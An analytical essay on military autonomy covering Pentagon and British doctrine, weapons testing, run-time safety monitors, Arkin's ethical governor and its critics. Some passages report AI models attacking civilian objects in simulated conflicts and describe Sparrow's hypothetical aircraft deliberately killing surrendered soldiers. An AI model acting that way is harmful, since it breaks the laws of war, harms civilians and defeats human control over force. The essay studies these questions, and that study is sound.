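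The Predator figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. People closely controlled the aircraft, and the extra analysts were needed because it stayed up for so long and commanders wanted so much video. The extra work came from using a new machine and had little to do with autonomy. Some tasks can also pass from people to machines with few problems. According to the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014), most of its unmanned aircraft by then landed themselves, with greater accuracy, fewer accidents and less training than when people landed them.

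The task force itself recommended replacing some operators. Two soldiers often worked full-time on one small drone, one flying it and the other watching the video. The task force thought that existing software could plan the search and flag objects of interest, so that one part-time operator could handle several drones. Its objection to "direct human replacement" therefore concerns the purpose of the whole system and does not rule out cutting particular jobs. The substitution myth is most useful as a reminder that a planner who subtracts the posts that software removes should also add the posts it creates. Mathewson's table of pilots in 2009 did not include these new posts.

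### A defence of levels

Levels of autonomy are still used despite the Defense Science Board's criticism, largely because buyers need a short way to describe what a system can do. An official comparing bids, or explaining one to Congress, can say that a vehicle acts alone within an assigned task and expect listeners to understand. Carmakers and regulators use a six-level scale of driving automation for the same reason, despite similar objections from researchers.

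In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on people working with different degrees of automation. More automation generally meant better routine performance and a lighter workload, but worse performance when the automation failed. The harm was greatest once the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action, so a buyer would want to know which of these a product does. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the Air Force, argued in 2018 that designers have to decide how much the machine will do, and that levels of automation are names for their options.

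Sheridan had already helped to revise the scheme in 2000, when he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. On the road patrol, automation could be high for finding disturbed earth and low for deciding whether to leave the road. Separate levels answer the complaint that no single level fits a whole mission, but they do not help with the neglected displays, and a level is still too vague for a contract. A manufacturer learns much more from "lands within 30 minutes of losing its link" than from "level 3". Levels are good enough for a first conversation between buyer and seller, but they cause problems when engineers design to them.

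### Where the board expected autonomy to pay

The board returned to the subject with more urgency in its 2016 *Summer Study on Autonomy*. It told the Pentagon to speed up its use of autonomy, partly because adversaries would exploit the technology too. The study distinguished "autonomy at rest" (software that plans or advises) from "autonomy in motion" (robots and vehicles). Autonomy at rest gets less attention but could relieve many of the people in the lower rows of the table above.

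In the board's view, autonomy is most useful where decisions must be very fast, data are plentiful and varied, communications are unreliable, the action is complex, the mission is dangerous or the work lasts very long. Undersea mine hunting is a strong candidate because it is dangerous and slow, and seawater blocks radio. The road patrol meets only some of the conditions. It is long and produces far too much video, but the communications link is good and nobody has to decide within a second. By the board's reasoning, the Pentagon should buy software that screens the video before it buys software that decides to attack.

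The 2012 study defined autonomy as a capability of the person and the machine together, while the 2016 study defined it as the machine's own ability to choose among courses of action. The later definition moved attention back towards the computer, a focus the 2012 task force had criticized.

### What the roadmaps adopted

The 2011 roadmap came out while the task force was finishing its work, and already contained part of the task force's argument. Borrowing a remark from the design researcher Donald Norman, the Department of Defense wrote that automated assistance "changes the nature of the task itself". It wanted the operator to "work the mission" rather than the system, and proposed autonomy that would adjust to the operator's workload. It also warned that automation could draw human attention away from dangerous decisions. But it included a table of four levels of autonomy on the same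 page as this advice, and named less reliance on operators and analysts as the goal of autonomy.

The next edition departed from the board's position on manpower. It lists "take the 'man' out of unmanned" among the things that unmanned systems must do. The Department of Defense explained that personnel were its greatest single cost. Money was short, and the request for developing and buying unmanned aircraft had just fallen by a third in a year. In 2018 the department still wanted one operator to control many systems, but it expected greater autonomy to change training, personnel management and the structure of the force. This was closer to the board's position, because it treated the remaining people as a design problem as well as a cost.

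In the 2013–2038 edition, the planners again used the human brain as a standard. They observed that people adapt to changes and predict what will happen next, and concluded that "the algorithms must act as the human brain does". Unlike the 2005 planners, they gave no processor speeds. They admitted that automation is only as good as its programmers, who would have to keep correcting the software as they learned how people in an area normally behave. Such a robot would therefore still depend on people to tell it what was normal.

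The same edition describes an Army experiment much closer to the board's idea. Soldiers are searching for a fugitive and cannot safely split up, so their commander tells a robot to "cover the back door". The robot has to understand the order, find the door and a good place to watch it, report anything important and rejoin the unit. It replaces nobody in the squad but lets four or five soldiers do a job that would otherwise need more.

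The wording on weapons became looser. In 2011 the Department of Defense promised that people would keep control over the use of force and the choice of individual targets "for the foreseeable future". In one of the stories at the front of the same document, an imaginary aircraft, the MQ-1000, shoots down a hostile drone by itself because the rules of engagement allow it. The next edition left out the promise and said that the department would "carefully consider" autonomy in weapons, with a policy review before novel ones were developed. But it also recorded that engineers had increased human control over the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small munition meant to find its own targets, by adding a link through which a person could redirect it or call off the attack.

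By 2018 the planners expected an armed robotic wingman to do most of the identifying, tracking and ranking of targets. The operator would concentrate on the threat the wingman had picked out and on deciding whether to engage. This keeps a human in the loop, but in much the same position as the Patriot crews in 2003, who had to judge something that software had already labelled.

The meaning of "teaming" changed between the editions. In the earlier two, it mostly meant sending crewed and uncrewed vehicles out together. In one scenario from the 2013–2038 edition, an F-35 commands unmanned aircraft that jam radars and relay messages. Such a team could operate even if people controlled every drone remotely. The 2018 roadmap has a chapter on collaboration between a person and software. The Department of Defense wanted displays that show what the machine is going to do and let the person and the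 machine share decisions, and it expected robots to develop from tools "into full teammates".

It is hard to say how much of this came from the task force. The 2018 planners dropped the table of levels, as the board had urged in 2012. But their list of founding documents includes the board's 2016 study and not the 2012 one, and they copied the 2016 study's definition of autonomy almost word for word. The idea of teams spread through the Pentagon more easily than the three-part framework for designing them, which the planners did not adopt.

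### Testing a machine that adapts

The Defense Science Board found in 2012 that no autonomous unmanned system had formally completed operational testing before it went into service. The military had needed the machines immediately for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. More time would have helped only up to a point, because testers were used to checking every requirement along every path through a program, and autonomous systems can have too many paths to check. If a drone's behaviour depends on 20 conditions, such as wind, light and traffic, and each has five possible values, there are 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. Testing them all at one a second would take about three million years.

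Testers therefore try a sample of conditions and assume that the machine behaves similarly in between. This assumption is reasonable for a wing, which bends slightly more when the wind is slightly stronger, but risky for a neural network, which may label two nearly identical pictures differently.

They can also fly the machine for a long time and count the accidents. If accidents happen at a rate of *p* per hour, the chance of flying *n* hours without one is about e^(−pn). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below *p*, testers need a run of accident-free hours so long that it would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening at that rate. This gives

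n = 3/p.

The early Predators had about 20 serious accidents per 100,000 hours. Showing that new software was safer would take 15,000 hours without an accident. Showing that its accident rate was a tenth of theirs, roughly the level of crewed aircraft, would take 150,000 accident-free hours, or 17 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The calculation assumes that the software doesn't change during the test, which is false if it keeps learning, and that conditions in the next war will resemble those on the test range.

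The Department of Defense had already conceded in 2011 that no process could guarantee error-free operation of a complex system. The task force asked for tests that include the operators and commanders, because a machine that works well alone may still mislead its users. It also wanted brittleness measured early enough to change the design.

By 2018 the Department of Defense had placed much of its hope in run-time assurance, in which engineers surround complicated software with a simple monitor that they can test thoroughly. On the road patrol, software that had learned to choose its own orbits could do so freely while the monitor checked altitude, fuel and the edge of the permitted area. If the aircraft was about to break a limit, a simple autopilot would take over and bring it home. The F-16 has had a similar system since 2014, but it overrides the pilot instead of other software. When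 the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up, which has saved at least a dozen pilots.

Run-time assurance is much more promising for flying than for choosing targets. A monitor works when engineers can define the danger by things they can measure, such as height or fuel. Nobody can write a simple check for whether men beside a road are burying a bomb or mending a drain. If such a check existed, the aircraft could use it in place of the complicated software.

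The 2018 planners accepted that no single method would be enough. They proposed combining results from several methods in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. This lets others inspect the reasoning, but a well-organized argument can still be wrong, and the planners called for research on how to verify the argument itself.

The Pentagon's written guidance has since improved. In December 2024 it issued a manual on the operational testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems, and in February 2025 it issued guidebooks on testing them during development. These recommend run-time monitors, assurance cases and testing that continues after delivery. There is still no generally accepted way to certify software that would keep learning in combat. Developers mostly avoid the problem by freezing the software before delivery and treating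 each update as a new version that needs its own tests.

Fewer people are now available to do or check this work. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, cut the office that oversees operational testing to 46 people, about half its previous staff. His AI strategy of January 2026 listed testing and certification among the obstacles to rapid fielding, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. It also called for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. A month is enough to run a model through a standard set of questions, but it leaves very little time to find out how crews behave when the model is wrong, which is the kind of test the task force wanted in 2012.

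## The British definition of autonomy as human-level understanding

American planners disagreed about how much autonomy to aim for, but they generally used the word for machines that already existed. In March 2011 the British Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for aircraft that could understand a situation as well as a person can, and said that no unmanned aircraft in service or in development met that standard. The Pentagon's early roadmaps had made a brain-like computer the end point of a long development, whereas the ministry used a similar standard to decide which machines could be called autonomous.

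The definition appeared in the Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a joint doctrine note. The retired RAF officer Ian Shields explains in *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review for the RAF's journal, that staff check such notes less rigorously than formal doctrine in order to publish them quickly. Britain had little else to guide it. Its last roadmap for unmanned aircraft dated from 2005, and its forces had bought or leased every unmanned aircraft they flew to meet urgent wartime needs.

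### Automated or autonomous

Under the ministry's definitions, an automated system follows rules set in advance, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It can choose among courses of action to achieve what its commander wants, and it does not depend on human oversight, though a person may still be watching. If ordered to keep a convoy safe, an automated aircraft would need someone to turn the order into an orbit and a list of objects to look for. An autonomous aircraft would work these out itself and detect if the convoy had taken another road.

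The ministry added that autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware" and would respond at least as well as a crewed aircraft. A machine that followed rules without human-level understanding was only automated, however complicated the rules.

The note does not follow this definition consistently. Its pages on law call C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, fully automated, but its discussion of ethics a few pages later calls it an autonomous weapon system. The note's technical forecast is a bigger problem for the definition. It predicts that automated systems will become "broadly capable of the same levels of functionality" as autonomous ones, while being easier to certify. If so, two machines could do the same job and only one of them would count as autonomous.

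The Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) adopted the definition into formal doctrine almost unchanged. The ministry stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them", and it thought such weapons might never exist. It also wrote that its terms were tied to its policy on autonomous weapons. The definition therefore determined which weapons the promise ruled out.

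### A weapon outside the promise

Suppose the British Army buys a loitering weapon, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. An operator marks a ten-kilometre square on a map, picks "tank" from a menu and launches the weapon. The weapon compares its camera's pictures with stored images of tanks and attacks the first good match. Nobody approves the target, and nobody can call off the attack because the weapon has no data link.

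This loitering weapon follows rules that people wrote beforehand. It does not understand why the commander wants the tanks destroyed, and it would attack one whose crew were climbing out to surrender. Under the British definition, that lack of understanding makes it automated rather than autonomous, so the ministry could have bought thousands without breaking its promise about fully autonomous weapons. Elsewhere in the 2017 doctrine, the promise covers "armed autonomous aircraft systems". The weapon falls outside that wording both because it is automated and because the ministry did not count a machine as an unmanned aircraft if its main purpose was to deliver a warhead and it was not meant to come back.

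Under the American definition, the same weapon is autonomous because it selects and engages targets without further action by an operator, regardless of how well it understands the battle.

| | British doctrine, 2011 and 2017 | American policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reaper that lands itself, with a crew who choose its targets | partly automated | not an autonomous weapon |
| C-RAM firing at rockets in automatic mode | automated | autonomous, with human supervision |
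| Loitering weapon that picks its own tanks | automated | autonomous |
| Imaginary weapon that understands its commander's intent and picks its own targets | autonomous | autonomous |

Britain had other safeguards besides the label. Military lawyers review every new British weapon under a protocol to the Geneva Conventions, whatever the ministry calls it. The ministry also promised in 2017 that the operation of its weapons would "always be under human control". But it explained that a person always helps to set the parameters for a weapon's automatic mode, as the operator did by marking the square and picking "tank".

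In 2011 the Ministry of Defence had been franker about how close such weapons were. It called letting an aircraft fire based on its own sensor data "only a small technical step" from what existed. It thought this would be legal if the software could properly apply the laws of war, which require an attacker to tell soldiers from civilians and to weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain. Proving that the software could do this would be extremely expensive. The ministry said it had no intention of developing systems without human intervention in the chain of command over weapons. That statement didn't depend on the word "autonomous", and it might have covered the loitering weapon, unless launching it counts as the intervention.

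Neural networks have made the British categories harder to apply. If a weapon recognises tanks with a neural network, its makers cannot state the rule it follows, so it is not clearly automated, but it is also far from human understanding. The top category has become less clear too. In 2011 the ministry reported a rough consensus that artificial intelligence would arrive in 5 to 15 years, or by 2026. Today's general-purpose models follow complicated orders in ordinary language, but whether they understand "higher-level intent" is unclear because the ministry never set a test for it.

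### The case for a high threshold

The ministry used a strict definition to avoid misleading the public. Manufacturers often call an aircraft autonomous if it can take off, hold its height or fly home after losing contact with its operator. If the ministry did the same, a newspaper reader could reasonably conclude that an aircraft able to land by itself also chose whom to kill. For the same reason, the ministry suggested that staff say "remotely piloted" instead of "unmanned" when talking to journalists.

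The distinction also fits the ministry's view of responsibility. In 2011 it held that the last person to authorise an attack is legally responsible for it, which assumes that the weapon behaves as that person expects. A commander can more easily take responsibility for a machine that follows known rules than for one that makes its own plans. A lower threshold would also have counted Phalanx as autonomous, a gun that has defended ships against missiles since the 1980s and that few people want to ban.

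These are good reasons to treat automatic landing differently from killing, but they don't require a threshold as high as human understanding. The American definition is based on who chooses the target, which is enough to exclude an aircraft that lands itself. Knowing a system's rules also doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will be predictable. The designers of the loitering weapon know exactly how it matches pictures, but they can't know what will drive into the square. The ministry itself wrote that predictability tends to fall as the mission and its surroundings become more complex.

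Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, thought the definition made the promise nearly worthless. It argued in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* that the ministry had placed the problem so far in the future that developers were free to build systems in which computers repeatedly choose targets. The loitering weapon is a fair example of such a system.

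### The House of Lords objects

In April 2018 the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of other countries. It wanted a new one within eight months, according to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*. The definitions used by the United States, Norway and France considered the degree of human involvement, Airforce Technology reported. The committee thought that Britain's position limited its part in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It also feared an "ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry", according to SCL's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

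The ministry refused about two weeks later. In its answer of 1 May, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2018), it said that it had no plans to change the definition and that the United Nations talks were still going on. In another answer on Parallel Parliament, the government later added that those talks had produced no agreed definition. That was true, but it didn't address the committee's request for a definition the same as or similar to those of other countries. Several governments had written similar definitions without waiting for a treaty.

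That summer, Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) welcomed signs of flexibility in a new ministry paper on human-machine teaming and attributed them partly to pressure from Parliament.

In December 2023, a second Lords committee, reporting on AI in weapons, complained instead that Britain now had no working definition of an autonomous weapon. It proposed two definitions. A fully autonomous weapon, once switched on, could recognise, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further input from an operator. A partially autonomous weapon would have some freedom to decide in critical functions such as identification or engagement. The first definition is close to the American one, and the loitering weapon would meet it.

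The government refused again in the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), but this time it was open about its reason. It argued that campaigners tend to treat any official definition as a starting point for a ban, and that a ban would threaten British interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine and other potential adversaries had made no similar commitments. It also held that the laws of war already prohibit the irresponsible uses that worried the committee.

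The United States has had a definition since 2012 and has used it to regulate such weapons without banning them, which weakens the government's understandable fear of a ban. The government's stronger objection is that the committee's wording covers what a system *can* do, so it might include a weapon that is able to choose targets even if the armed forces have locked it to require a person's approval. Defining the weapons by how they are used instead could probably fix that. Critics told Computer Weekly (*Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*) that the government was only confirming a course it had already chosen. Computer Weekly also reported that the Lords were divided when they debated the matter in April 2024, with some peers wanting fewer restraints so that Britain could get ahead of its adversaries.

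### Involvement that depends on the context

Meanwhile, in June 2022, Britain had adopted a policy that did not depend on a definition of autonomy. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in AI weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Because the rule applies to what a weapon does, it covers the loitering weapon whether anyone calls it automated or autonomous, which closes the main gap in the 2017 promise.

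The ministry's AI strategy, published at the same time, also brought the word "autonomy" back down to earth. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* reproduces its scale, which has five steps:

1. A person operates the machine.
2. The machine assists the operator.
3. It carries out preset tasks that the operator starts.
4. It acts under supervision, in specified conditions, once the operator has selected the action.
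5. It makes independent decisions within goals that people define.

A buyer could put the loitering weapon at step 3, because searching the square is a preset task, or at step 5, because the weapon selects the tank itself. The American task force of 2012 had complained about scales of autonomy for much the same reason.

The difficulty now is deciding what "context-appropriate" means. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence explained that an engagement at sea, or a fast defensive system, might justify more autonomy than fighting in a city. It also counted people's decisions throughout a weapon's life as involvement, including decisions about testing, training, setting limits and investigating afterwards. This is sensible up to a point, since bad testing can kill people, just as a bad decision to fire can. But a weapon could satisfy the rule without anybody approving a particular attack, and the ministry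 has set no minimum level of human involvement. An outsider cannot tell beforehand whether the loitering weapon would be acceptable in open desert or near a village.

The armed forces now freely use the word "autonomous", which was once forbidden. The RAF calls its planned uncrewed aircraft autonomous collaborative platforms and maintains that the technology is "ready now". Under the 2017 definition, this would mean that the RAF had machines with human-level understanding. The ministry has withdrawn the 2017 doctrine but kept its promise about fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026, Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* quoted it as having "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon". Without an official definition of autonomy, it is hard to say what that rules out.

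The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 promised a tenfold increase in the "lethality" of British forces over ten years, partly through autonomy. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that would develop software for Asgard, a programme to find and strike targets faster. The software is for the decision stage, between sensing a target and attacking it, and the ministry describes it as support for the people who decide. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the government's new investment plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030.

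### "Our adversaries won't care"

At the end of May 2026 the Financial Times reported that British officials were considering whether to relax the requirement that people choose targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes one of them as saying "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". A fuller account in Greek, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026), identifies the main speaker as Al Carns, then the armed forces minister. He wanted to be able to remove the human from the process when necessary, and pointed out that some British missiles could already find and attack targets with limited human intervention.

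Carns also said that his view did not contradict official policy and that Britain would keep to strict rules. He seems to have been right about the policy. The 2022 rule requires human involvement that suits the circumstances, and a minister can argue that in some circumstances it is enough for a person to set the limits before releasing the weapon. Britain may therefore be able to let AI choose targets without repealing anything. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, warned that removing people from targeting decisions could considerably strain existing legal frameworks.

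The government that took office later in 2026 has expanded Britain's work on military AI. In August, Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an agreement that lets Britain train its systems on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use the technology. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the British campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raises the more basic problem that the ministry does not record the harm its attacks do to civilians. Without such records, the ministry would struggle to find out whether the human involvement it had judged appropriate was enough.

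## Ronald Arkin's ethical control software and its critics

In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence thought that an aircraft could lawfully choose its own targets if its software could apply the laws of war. By then Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had spent several years writing such software. He had proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. The roadmaps had compared machines with pilots on speed or skill, whereas Arkin compared them with soldiers on conduct. He expected armed robots to make mistakes but still obey the laws of war better than people do.

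### Why a machine might behave better than a soldier

Arkin's main premise is that a robot has no need to protect itself. If a driver speeds up at a checkpoint, a soldier may have to shoot before finding out why, but a robot can wait or block the road, because the army loses only a machine if the driver attacks. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin adds that robots need not feel fear or anger. He also expects them to carry better sensors than people have and to combine reports from many sources before they fire.

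Arkin thinks machines can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people.

Some of Arkin's premises also support remote control. An operator in Nevada, who is in no danger from a driver at a checkpoint, can also wait before firing. Software can have fixed assumptions built into it too, as the Patriot computer did when it classified a British Tornado as a missile. Software's lack of anger is a better argument for autonomy, because remote operators can still get angry.

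Arkin drew his evidence of how soldiers behave from a 2006 survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office.

| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
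| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10 percent admitted mistreating noncombatants, and 17 percent thought that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have mistreated someone.

These figures are bad, but they don't measure how often troops break the laws of war when they choose targets. By "mistreating", the survey team meant hitting or kicking a noncombatant or damaging property without need, which software that controls a weapon would not prevent. *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making* points out that the team wrote its ethics questions from scratch and had no earlier results to compare the answers with. The survey also covered troops on the ground, many of whom had lost friends, while Arkin's first simulated robots were aircraft. Comparing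 his software with a Predator crew would be a fairer test.

### Prohibitions, obligations and the permission rule

Arkin left the robot's ordinary control software unchanged and put a second program between it and the weapons. He called this program the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. When the control software orders an attack, the governor checks the order against a list of prohibitions and a list of obligations. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The obligations state what the robot must attack and come from the rules of engagement for the mission.

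Each rule has a description for people to read and a logical form for the computer. The rule on cultural property, for instance, blocks an attack if the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2016), Arkin, Ulam and Wagner set out the whole procedure. The robot may fire only if

1. a person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and the attack is militarily necessary;
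2. the robot's certainty about what the target is reaches a threshold set for the mission;
3. the attack breaks no prohibition;
4. at least one obligation requires the attack; and
5. some combination of weapon and release point keeps the expected harm to civilians within the limit for a target of that importance.

If any condition fails, Arkin's robot holds its fire, and if a prohibition is the reason, it reports which one. If the target has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, the robot calls for friendly forces to take the target prisoner. The fourth condition makes the rule stricter than the law, which generally lets a soldier shoot an enemy fighter even when the day's orders don't call for it.

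### A funeral and a convoy

The researchers tested the governor in MissionLab, their laboratory's simulator. In one test, an unmanned aircraft detects enemy soldiers at a funeral inside an area where it is permitted to attack. The control software orders an attack because the researchers had set it to attack every enemy it identified. The governor identifies the cemetery as cultural property, blocks the attack and reports the reason to the commander.

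The mourners survive because of where they are standing. The software cannot recognize a funeral, so this prohibition would not have protected the same men if they had been carrying the coffin along an ordinary road.

A second test reaches the fifth condition. The aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. Attacking the convoy breaks no prohibition, and the mission's obligations include engaging enemy convoys. The software then has to choose a weapon. The researchers had invented the figures for each weapon. A 500-pound bomb had a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy but could kill civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had a 20 percent chance and endangered civilians within 20 feet.

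The software starts with the most effective weapon, the bomb, and tries one release point after another. It rejects points that would damage the hospital, which is prohibited, and points that would damage the apartment building, because too many people would die for a target of moderate importance. It chooses a point that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

The software evaluates a weaker weapon only if it finds no acceptable release point for the stronger one, so it never checks whether a Hellfire would have spared the taxi. This fits badly with the principle that Arkin took from the philosopher Michael Walzer, which requires an attacker to try actively to reduce harm to civilians. A programmer could easily make the software compare all the weapons, but somebody would still have to decide how much lower a chance of destroying the convoy to accept in order to protect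 the people in the taxi.

### Guilt as a number

A second program, the ethical adaptor, deals with attacks that go wrong. It keeps a running total called guilt, which rises when an attack does more harm than the robot predicted or when people criticise the robot's conduct. Arkin and his colleagues say that the word refers only to a variable and that the robot feels nothing.

In one simulation, an aircraft bombs an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians or their property. Two civilians die and a building is badly damaged. With the researchers' placeholder weights, and leaving out the terms for criticism and for the robot's own threshold, the guilt is

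0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

Each death adds 1 point, exceeding the permitted level of civilian deaths adds 50, and exceeding the permitted damage to buildings adds 25. The factor of 0.75 applies to a mission of medium importance. As the total rises, the adaptor switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. At 100 it switches them all off until people have reviewed the mission, though the robot can still fly reconnaissance. A second attack like the first would bring the total to 115.5.

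This is a sensible safeguard against a machine that keeps repeating one mistake, as Scharre feared a fully autonomous Patriot might. It works only if the robot receives information about what it has done, and in the simulation soldiers on the ground reported the deaths. Under the placeholder weights, a civilian death within the permitted level adds only 0.75 points, so it would take about 133 such deaths to disarm the robot, and more on a more important mission, because the factor is lower.

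### The responsibility adviser

The third program, the responsibility adviser, is for the people who send the robot out. Before a mission, the operator must confirm that their training is up to date, read each obligation with its justification, and tick a box for each obligation. The operator also reads what ethicists thought of similar past missions. During the mission, a person can override a prohibition, but only by explicitly taking responsibility for the result.

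A list of ticked boxes is good evidence of who approved what, but weaker evidence that the person thought about it. People can tick boxes quickly, as they do when accepting a website's terms, and the Patriot crews trusted their computer even though far more was at stake.

In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin reported to the Army that the team had working prototypes of all three programs in the simulator. The tests showed that the rules worked as written when given correct facts. They involved no armed robot, and the governor took the identification of each target as given. *Communications of the ACM* reported that it was unclear whether the Pentagon would ever use the system.

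### Telling civilians from fighters

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, thought Arkin had left out the hard part, which was telling civilians from fighters. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) gave three reasons why robots could not do this. Their sensors could detect a person but reveal little else about them. Programmers had no definition of a civilian they could code, since the law mostly defines civilians as people who are not combatants. And robots lacked the common sense to understand a situation. He used the example of Harpy, an Israeli weapon that dives onto enemy radars but cannot tell whether a radar is at an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school.

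Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) added that a soldier distinguishes a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter by understanding what the person intends, and that a robot could not do this.

Sharkey also divided the problem of proportionality into an easy part and a hard part. The easy part is choosing the weapon and aim point that do the least harm, and the US military already had software for it. The hard part is deciding whether the military gain justifies any civilian deaths at all. Arkin's software handles the easy part by searching for release points. For the hard part, it looks up the permitted level of civilian harm in a small table that the researchers filled in with hypothetical values. The table allows no harm to civilians for targets of the lowest importance and a high level for targets of the highest importance.

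Sharkey overstates his case when he writes that the system cannot make inferences, because the prototype applied logical rules to facts. But he is right that the prototype depended on others to supply those facts. Arkin and his colleagues concede this, writing that identifying targets reliably was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations".

Arkin's best reply is that a robot can hold its fire when its confidence in an identification is low. If the confidence threshold for firing is high enough, poor recognition leads to missed targets instead of dead civilians. This works as long as the robot's confidence estimates are accurate. A neural network can assign high confidence to a wrong identification when a scene is unlike any it was trained on, and a high threshold then gives no protection.

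Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar then at the US Naval War College, gave Human Rights Watch a different reply in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), arguing that a weapon isn't unlawful merely because someone could use it unlawfully. A machine that cannot recognise civilians might be legal in a stretch of desert or sea where there are none. This is a strong answer to the claim that all such weapons are illegal, but it does little to support Arkin's hope of protecting civilians, because it applies to places without them.

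### What language models change

Sharkey suspected in 2012 that robots might gain some limited visual discrimination, in narrow conditions, within fifty years. That was much too pessimistic, since neural networks could name objects in photographs as well as people could about three years later. Language models have since weakened his argument about definitions too, because they learn how lawyers and soldiers use the word "civilian" from large amounts of text and don't need a formula for it.

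The Red Cross has published guidance on when a civilian who joins in the fighting becomes a lawful target. The civilian's act must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause it directly and must be meant to help one side against the other. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, used this guidance in 2012 as an example of rules that need human interpretation, and he knew of no program that could weigh conflicting legal arguments. Today's AI models can apply the three tests to a written case, such as that of a farmer who hides ammunition, weigh the arguments on both sides and reach a conclusion.

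In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent and was not influenced by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, as the judges had been. Arkin wanted this kind of consistency, although a judge might say that the law leaves room for mercy.

Models have done worse when they chose the targets themselves. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models sometimes attacked civilian objects, and they tolerated more harm as a crisis went on. Much stronger models have replaced these, and their better reasoning should help with legal analysis. But a model that can analyze the law correctly can still break it in pursuit of a goal, so an army would have to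 test for restraint separately.

Hard proportionality is difficult to test because there is no agreed set of right answers. For *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Daniel Statman and colleagues gave military officers and academic experts the same cases and found wide disagreement about how many civilian deaths were acceptable. This weakens the case for leaving such decisions to people, but it also means that nobody can prove a machine decides better.

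Both experiments with models also started from a written description. A robot has to produce its own description from a camera, and if it mistakes a farmer's rake for a rifle, even a careful legal analysis of that description is useless.

Language models pose a further problem for Arkin. He kept machine learning out of the ethical parts of his design so that people could read the rules, and nobody can read a language model's rules in the same way. Engineers could reduce this problem by letting a model flag doubtful shots and block them, but never authorise one. Its mistakes would then let targets escape, and the readable rules would still have to permit every attack.

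### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow (2007), a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, asks in *Killer Robots* who would be to blame for a crime that a machine chose to commit. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs and kills soldiers it knows have surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources.

Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine itself could be held responsible for what the machine does. The programmers may have warned the buyer of the risk, and if the machine learns from experience, they could not have predicted what it would do. The commander who sent it is responsible as an officer is for a stray artillery shell, but Sparrow thinks this becomes unfair once the machine really chooses its own targets. To punish the machine, we would have to be able to make it suffer in a way that we took as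 seriously as a person's suffering, and Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet that condition.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Children make their own choices, so their commander does not fully control them, yet they are too young to bear the blame. He believes someone must be able to answer for every death in a war, both out of respect for the enemy and to deter crimes. He concludes that using these weapons would be unjust to the victims if nobody is punished, or to the officer if the officer is punished.

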